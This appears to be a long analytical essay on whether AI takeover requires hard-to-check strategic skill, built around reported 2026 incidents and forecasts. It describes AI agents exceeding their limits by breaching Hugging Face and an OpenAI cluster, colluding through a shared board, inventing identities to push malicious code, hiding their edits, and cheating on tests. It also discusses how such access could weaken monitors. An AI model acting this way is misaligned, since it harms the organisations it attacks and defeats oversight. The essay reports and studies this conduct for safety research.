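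Most of the attackers stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. But other agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI discovered what had happened after a security alert on 19 July. The agents had obtained some of Hugging Face's private data and passwords to its internal systems. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

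Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI rejects the claims.

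The investigators could read only a small part of the record themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and its analysis contained errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. They warn that its summaries may make the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The broad facts are more certain, because OpenAI's separate report also describes the shared message board, the division of labour and the narrow aim.

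### Other tests that reached real people

Later that month, AISI gave models a hacking challenge in a setting with internet access. AISI found that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse filters switched off.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by slipping malicious code into open-source software, which anyone can inspect and propose changes to. It researched the volunteers who maintained the software, invented online identities, and used them to press one volunteer to approve the code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The volunteer noticed the code was malicious and rejected it.

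AISI knows of no real-world harm from these runs. According to the technical paper, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the model thought the volunteer was part of the exercise, its lies are weaker evidence that it is willing to deceive people, but they would still show that it turned to social tactics without being told to.

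Anthropic's own tests also went wrong. At the end of July, the company disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during badly configured cyber tests since April. Mythos 5 had published malicious software that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident in September.

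### What the incidents show about judgement and transfer

Nobody had asked the agents to form a team, trade favours or invent fake people. Someone who expects skills learned on checkable tasks to transfer well to tasks that cannot be checked could take this as confirmation, because models that had practised on software went on to manage each other and lie to a stranger.

The evidence for that is mixed. OpenAI does train some agents to divide work among themselves, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training. It also found that such communication became more common during a training run, so the agents probably had some direct practice. Their additions, such as mailboxes, vetoes and signatures, resemble practices in offices and online projects, which they could have learned about from text. The incident therefore shows skill at teamwork spreading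 from practice at related tasks and from imitation, but not that solving coding problems is enough to produce it.

The fake identities are better evidence that the agent was inclined to deceive people than that it was good at it, because the trick failed. But we can't infer much from one refusal about how often such tricks would work. If each volunteer had a 1% chance of giving in, an agent that approached a hundred of them independently would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

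People have succeeded at a slower version of the same plan. Somebody spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, while apparently fake accounts pressed its tired maintainer to share control. The contributor then added a backdoor, which an engineer found by chance in 2024 after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual. AISI's runs lasted four days, so they didn't test whether an agent could build up trust over years. An AI developer would struggle to train an agent to do this, because each attempt would take years.

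The Hugging Face attack also weakens the hope that AI systems would refuse to conspire. Patel doubted that huge numbers of them would join the same plot, but hundreds of agents joined this attack, and some gave up their own chance of a good score to help. The models that ran rival vending machines did betray each other for profit, but the agents in the attack had much more in common. Nearly all were copies of one model, they faced the same obstacle, and many of those that gave up their chance had already concluded that they couldn't pass. Systems from different companies, with different tasks, might have much less reason to cooperate.

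The agents' biggest mistake, a false belief about the grader, fits the argument for delay very well. They could tell at once whether they had broken into a server, and they got steadily further in. But they couldn't easily test their belief about the grader, because grading happened after an agent finished. They were confident in that belief, and hundreds of them joined an attack that gained them nothing. A takeover plan that depended on a similar untested belief, such as which officials would change sides, could fail in the same way.

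The attack was still harmful despite the agent's bad judgement. The agent broke into Hugging Face's real systems because of a mistaken theory about a test. With better judgement, it would have submitted its flag and stopped. Some people think the gap between skill at tasks that can be checked and skill at tasks that cannot is itself the danger, and this case is close to what they fear.

The agents were also poor at secrecy, or had little interest in it. They posted their plans on a shared board and crashed an internal OpenAI service on 4 July through heavy use. Even so, OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. An agent had left the first message on 12 May, and one internal team saw signs of the problem later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the company failed to act on several such warnings. Since agents that barely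 hid their activity could carry on for ten weeks, an AI system might need less skill at concealment than the argument for delay assumes, at least against an organisation that isn't looking for such activity.

OpenAI says its current monitors, which were not running on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, since OpenAI improved some of the monitors with the incident in mind. OpenAI also found that agents can become over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Ordinary precautions therefore seem to help a lot when a company applies them, but criminals have no reason to apply them.

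### Criminals who leave the work to agents

By the autumn of 2026, criminals were using AI agents to carry out attacks with very little human effort. NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies* carries a Reuters report on one of them. Starting on 25 September, the hacker used agents to attack more than 1,200 company websites, with instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents got into over 100 of the sites, typically after about 23 hours. The campaign cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 per break-in.

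Researcher Snorre Fagerland, who discovered the campaign and had nearly three decades of experience, was impressed by some of the agents' work. In one case, they found no weakness in a company's main website and searched for other systems connected with it. After hours of trial and error, they reported getting in through a subtle flaw in a publicly reachable control panel. The known damage was limited. The farm equipment maker Deere saw no sign that the intruders had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said they had reached only a site with product support information. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took.

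In November, Google reported the first criminal system it had seen that both found and exploited software flaws without human involvement. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* explains that the system compared each program before and after a security update to work out what the update had fixed, then built an attack on anyone who hadn't installed the update. Its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

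Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports Google's view that AI attack tools give up stealth for speed and leave traces that are easy to detect. One would expect this if developers and criminals mostly judge agents by whether they break in. This weakness might not last, since developers could also score agents on how many alarms they set off in a simulated network. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), researchers expect the tools to need less human involvement as they improve.

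So far the attacks have used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and flaws that victims could have fixed. The security company Symantec studied an agent whose instructions allowed up to 100,000 harmful actions without human approval. It found only known techniques, but thought that combining them in one agent reduced the skill a criminal would need, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. The FBI said much the same on 13 November about ARTEX, a freely available agent system that criminals had used since at least August against targets including banks, governments and energy companies.

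This evidence supports the argument from misuse much more strongly than the laboratory trial did. Beginners with AI help in the trial were no better than others at completing the core biology tasks, because they still had to do the lab work by hand. In hacking, the agent does the work, and the person may contribute little more than a list of targets and a payment.

Some attacks already combine hacking with knowledge of how an organisation runs. India's national cybersecurity agency warned in November that AI-assisted attackers were abusing trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). This kind of fraud is also easy to score, by whether the money arrives.

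### Whether hacking alone could cause a catastrophe

The worst cyberattacks so far have caused great financial damage but very few deaths. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in June 2017, spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. A month earlier, the WannaCry program had led English hospitals to cancel about 19,000 appointments. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand. In 2024, an attack on a company that tests blood for London hospitals contributed to one patient's death, according to the hospital trust.

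A cyberattack would have to do about twenty times as much damage as NotPetya to reach $200 billion, which is roughly where OpenAI's definition of severe economic harm begins. The price of agents would be a minor obstacle, since attacking a million organisations would cost about $4 million at the rate the Chinese-speaking hacker paid. If the agents got into one in twelve, as they did in that campaign, they would have about 83,000 victims, and losses would have to average $2.4 million each to reach $200 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million to NotPetya, but most organisations have far less to lose, and defenders would probably react long before the agents had worked through a million targets. An attack would be more likely to cause losses on this scale if it hit something that many organisations depend on, such as a widely used program or a power grid.

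*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, imagines hackers damaging 50 generators in the north-eastern United States. The attack leaves 93 million people without power, with outages lasting weeks in some areas. It costs the American economy $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Lloyd's and Cambridge considered the scenario improbable, but it would meet OpenAI's definition. The hackers also spend months studying the grid and staying hidden, which takes more than skill at finding flaws.

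Most cyber damage is reversible, which gives defenders a large advantage. After NotPetya, Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. People can also fall back on paper, telephones and manual switches, as the Ukrainian engineers did. To turn a blackout into mass death, an attacker would have to keep breaking things faster than people could repair them, probably for weeks. By then, many people would be looking for the attacker, and an AI system that left obvious traces would be easy to find.

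Speed favours the attacker before that point. Microsoft had released fixes for the main flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya about two months before WannaCry and three months before NotPetya, but many organisations had not installed them. Attackers can learn from each fix what was wrong, so agents that can turn a new security update into an attack within hours make that delay much more dangerous. Defenders can use agents too, but the safeguards on commercial models sometimes hinder them. Forlini reports that when Hugging Face asked a commercial model for help during the July attack, the model refused, and the company used GLM 5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, instead.

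On this evidence, hacking skill could plausibly be enough to cause very large economic losses, even without much political or strategic judgement. Hacking alone seems much less likely to kill people on a massive scale or give an AI system lasting control.

Hacking could matter more to a takeover as a way for AI systems to escape their developers' control. In July, agents built by OpenAI gained administrator access to one of the company's clusters. OpenAI has not reported that they tried to copy themselves or interfere with the training of other models, and nothing suggests that they had either goal. A system that did could use the same kind of access to read its developer's plans, weaken its monitors or give a successor hidden aims. It would then have to stay hidden for months while people inspected, retrained and replaced the models around it, and capture-the-flag exercises give an agent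 little practice at staying hidden.

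## Predictions that would tell the views apart

Much of the evidence so far fits more than one view, partly because the three views do not all answer the same question. For example, AI systems might need political skill to take over the world but not to cause a catastrophe. Future observations could settle narrower disagreements about how well skills transfer, how much harm an AI system that plans poorly can do, and whether people catch serious mistakes in time.

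The table shows what we should expect to see if each position is right.

| Possible observation | If takeover waits on hard-to-check skill | If checkable skill is enough | If the gap is itself the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap between checkable and hard-to-check performance stays wide in newer models | Likely until companies collect practice data from real work | Could go either way | Likely, with more costly mistakes |
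| A model succeeds at a months-long project in a field absent from its training | Rare | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| AI research speeds up greatly, with no gain in business or negotiation | Likely, and takeover risk hardly rises | Could go either way, but risk rises regardless | Likely, and risk rises |
| A system that plans badly causes serious harm | Possible, but without lasting control | Likely | Likely, often through errors nobody caught |
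| Safety research lags behind capability research when AI automates both equally | Likely where safety work is hard to check | Could go either way | Likely |

A wide gap would therefore be good evidence that skills transfer poorly, but it wouldn't show whether poor transfer makes people safer.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers would need to give each new model the same pair of tests, one checkable and one not. METR (2026) used a suitable pair when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release. The checkable test was a clearly scored contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and the other used conceptual arguments that people had rated.

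Even with good tests, the answer may depend on the scale used. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on checkable tasks from 50% to 80%, and on hard-to-check tasks from 5% to 20%. The gap has widened from 45 to 60 percentage points, but the ratio of the two rates has fallen from ten to four, so by that measure the gap has narrowed. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

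Cheating can distort the comparison too. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such attempts as successes would make the model look better at checkable work than it is.

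### A long project in an unfamiliar field

In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra made a forecast of this kind, giving AI about a 20% chance of being able to organise a typical wedding for 100 guests by the end of the year, including finding a venue, negotiating with caterers and keeping a seating plan. When she reviewed her forecasts in August for Planned Obsolescence (2026), she thought AI was still very far from doing this. AI's progress in mathematics, however, was well ahead of her forecasts.

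That difference suggests the gap was wider than she had expected, but she made only ten forecasts of this kind. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

A fairer test would give several models and several capable human beginners the same budget and the same few months. Experts would judge the results without knowing who had produced them. The human group is important because many beginners would fail too. The main difficulty is finding a field that is absent from training, since companies do not publish everything they train their models on. Newer models might also come out before the test ended.

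Reed expects AI systems to master most kinds of work only after companies deploy them in it, perhaps one industry at a time. If he is right, performance in an industry should improve sharply after companies start collecting data from it, whereas if skills transfer well, much of the improvement should come earlier. However, companies will probably enter an industry when their models are already getting better at its work, which would make the two patterns harder to distinguish.

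### Faster research without better business sense

Part of this may already have happened. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but was very unsure of that share.

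If skills transfer well, scores in business and negotiation should also have started rising faster. Nearly every score rises with each new model, so a rise should count as a gain only if it exceeds the earlier trend. Researchers could choose a set of business and negotiation tests, extend their past trends, and check whether newer models score above them.

METR's estimate is a weak basis for this comparison. According to Infobae, METR warned that the estimate may overstate the real improvement because the tasks behind it are easy to verify, and that earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

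A doubling is also far short of full automation, the condition for one of Greenblatt's clearest predictions. He told Dwarkesh Patel that once AI fully automates AI research, he expects AI to beat people at every job, probably within a year. If three years passed after full automation and the best systems still could not run an ordinary company, that would be strong evidence against his view of transfer.

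### Harm and failures of safety research

If a system that planned badly caused a disaster, it would show that checkable skill can be enough for serious harm, but not that it is enough for takeover. Someone who thinks takeover requires political skill could still expect hacking agents to damage a power grid. That view would be refuted only if a system gained lasting control without the strategic skill its supporters consider necessary.

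Investigators would need measurements of the system's planning ability from before the disaster. Otherwise, people might assume the system planned well because the disaster was large. Investigators would also need to know how much of the planning a person had done, and how many similar systems had tried and failed.

A company could compare safety research with capability research by giving the same model equal time and computing power for each. Researchers could then plant known errors in both sets of studies and measure how many the reviewers find. Counting only the model's own mistakes that reviewers find would be misleading, because a field in which nobody can spot mistakes would appear to have few. If reviewers found 45 of 50 errors planted in capability studies but only 20 of 50 in safety studies, that would be evidence that safety research is harder to check. However, planted errors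 may be easier to find than natural ones, and one group of reviewers might be more experienced than the other.

Safety work could also fall behind because some checks take a fixed amount of time. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that as new models arrive faster, developers have less time to verify that the latest one is safe before it helps build the next. If a thorough check takes three months and new models arrive every six, developers have three months left to fix what they find, but they have none if models arrive every three months.

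### Dated forecasts and how they stand

Forecasts made since 2025 give some idea of who has been right so far. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in March that her January forecast for software already looked much too low. Greenblatt also seems to have underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research in 2026, judging by the forecast Zvi attributes to him in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

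| Forecast | Who made it, and when | How it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% time horizon of 24 hours on METR's tasks by the end of 2026, probably between 15 and 40 | Cotra, January 2026 | About a working week in November, on a suite with longer tasks |
| A 20% chance that AI could write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of 2026 | Cotra, January 2026 | Met "in spirit" by August, in her view, though AI may still explain its results too poorly |
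| A speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times from AI in 2026 | Greenblatt, as Zvi reports | METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2 times overall |
| A 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked software tasks by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of hours or days | Greenblatt, April 2026 | No public measurement settles it |
| AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields by early 2027 | Anthropic, March 2025; Greenblatt gave it about 6% in late 2025 | Open until mid-2027 |
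| Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, about 26% | Greenblatt, April 2026 | Open |
| Full automation of AI research around 2031, and systems that beat people at every job around 2033 | Greenblatt's medians, August 2026 | Open |

METR's working-week figure covers a broader mix of tasks than Greenblatt's forecast, which is about easily checked software tasks. If a working week is 40 hours and a working year is 2,000, his forecast requires models' horizon on easily checked software tasks to be at least 50 times their horizon on METR's suite. In April he estimated that the ratio was about 20.

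At the start of 2025, he gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. He cut this to about 15% later that year, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), then raised it in April 2026. In his post for Redwood Research, he gave a slightly higher chance, 30%, to a weaker milestone, at which a leading company would lose less by firing all its human AI researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020.

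The same post gives the forecast closest to the skills in dispute. Greenblatt's median date for AI contributing more than people to both AI production and winning wars, including strategy, tactics and logistics, was late 2034. His median for AI contributing more than people to AI research was early 2031. Cotra's comparable medians were mid-2032 for production, without warfare, and early 2030 for research. Both therefore expect AI to overtake people in AI research first, but not decades before it does so in the other skills.

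The gap between two median dates can also overstate the expected wait between them. In April, Greenblatt's median dates for AI matching people at AI research and for AI outperforming top experts at almost everything were about 3.5 years apart, but his median wait between the two was about 1.75 years. Each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, and these possible delays add up, which pushes the later median further back.

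The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, estimated in the summer of 2026 that the world was moving at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75% of that speed, a leading company would by mid-2027 rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The group assumes in its forecasts that only technical limits slow development. Naam thinks the original scenario greatly overestimates what AI can do in real research. Data from inside AI companies in 2027 should show whether he is right.

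In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt also said in advance that he would move his median for full automation to around mid-2029 if, by June 2026, AI made research engineers about three times as productive and usually completed tasks that took people several weeks. His median in August was still about 2031, which suggests that he didn't think this had happened. But Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in output before June, so people who trust such surveys might disagree unless a forecast like this also comes with an agreed way to measure the result.

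### How much one result should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much to learn from an observation. To compare weak transfer with strong transfer, we multiply the odds we started with by a ratio:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation if transfer is weak})}{P(\text{observation if transfer is strong})}$$

Suppose someone starts by giving weak transfer a 50% chance. The likelihoods below are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from data.

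| Observation | Assumed likelihood if transfer is weak | Assumed likelihood if transfer is strong | Belief in weak transfer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models fail a months-long project in an unfamiliar field | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Business scores then stay on their old trend while AI research speeds up | 60% | 30% | 80% |

Each observation is twice as likely if transfer is weak, so the odds of weak transfer go from 1:1 to 2:1 and then to 4:1. But this assumes that the observations are independent, and both failures might have the same cause, such as poor record-keeping software. If, given the failed project, the business result was 66% likely under weak transfer and 60% likely under strong transfer, it would raise the probability of weak transfer only from 67% to 69%.

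An observation that both views predict does little to distinguish them. Suppose another improvement in coding has a 95% chance if transfer is weak and a 90% chance if it is strong. Seeing that improvement would raise someone's confidence in weak transfer from 50% to only 51%. Much of the news about AI is of this kind, so people can read a lot of it and still not know which view is right.

The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence at first. Suppose catastrophes will happen once every five years on average if checkable skill is enough to cause them, and never otherwise. A single catastrophe would then settle the question, but too late to prevent the harm. A year without one would still have an 82% chance if checkable skill is enough, so it would lower the probability that checkable skill is enough only from 50% to 45%. Five such years in total would lower it to 27%.

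### The cost of waiting for proof

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit a year and would prevent a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 units. The precaution would be worth taking if the annual risk of the catastrophe were above 0.1%. At a risk of 0.1% a year, people would expect to wait about a thousand years for the catastrophe that showed the precaution was necessary.

This calculation shows why people may need to act on test results that are less conclusive than a disaster would be, such as results from long projects in unfamiliar fields and searches for planted errors. But it can't justify every precaution. Some would not work, and others would delay useful medicines or give governments too much control over AI. Anyone can make a precaution look worthwhile by assuming a large enough catastrophe.

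Those tests can give false reassurance, because a system that hid its strategic skill would fail them just as an unskilled system would. Patel raised a similar problem about good behaviour in alignment audits. Repeated failures should still lower estimates of the risk, but by less than if nobody suspected the systems of hiding their skill.

Companies can make themselves less tempted to wait for one more result by deciding beforehand what they will do at a given level of evidence. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to strengthen its protection against theft and monitor its own AI development more closely by the time it reaches its threshold of two years' progress in one year. In August, Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold, but after METR's report, Cotra thought they probably had, according to Zvi.

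A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain measurements. METR's central estimate was about 2 times, but the bottom of its range was 1.3. If Anthropic waited until the bottom of the range reached 2, and the range stayed proportionally as wide, the central estimate would be about 3.1.
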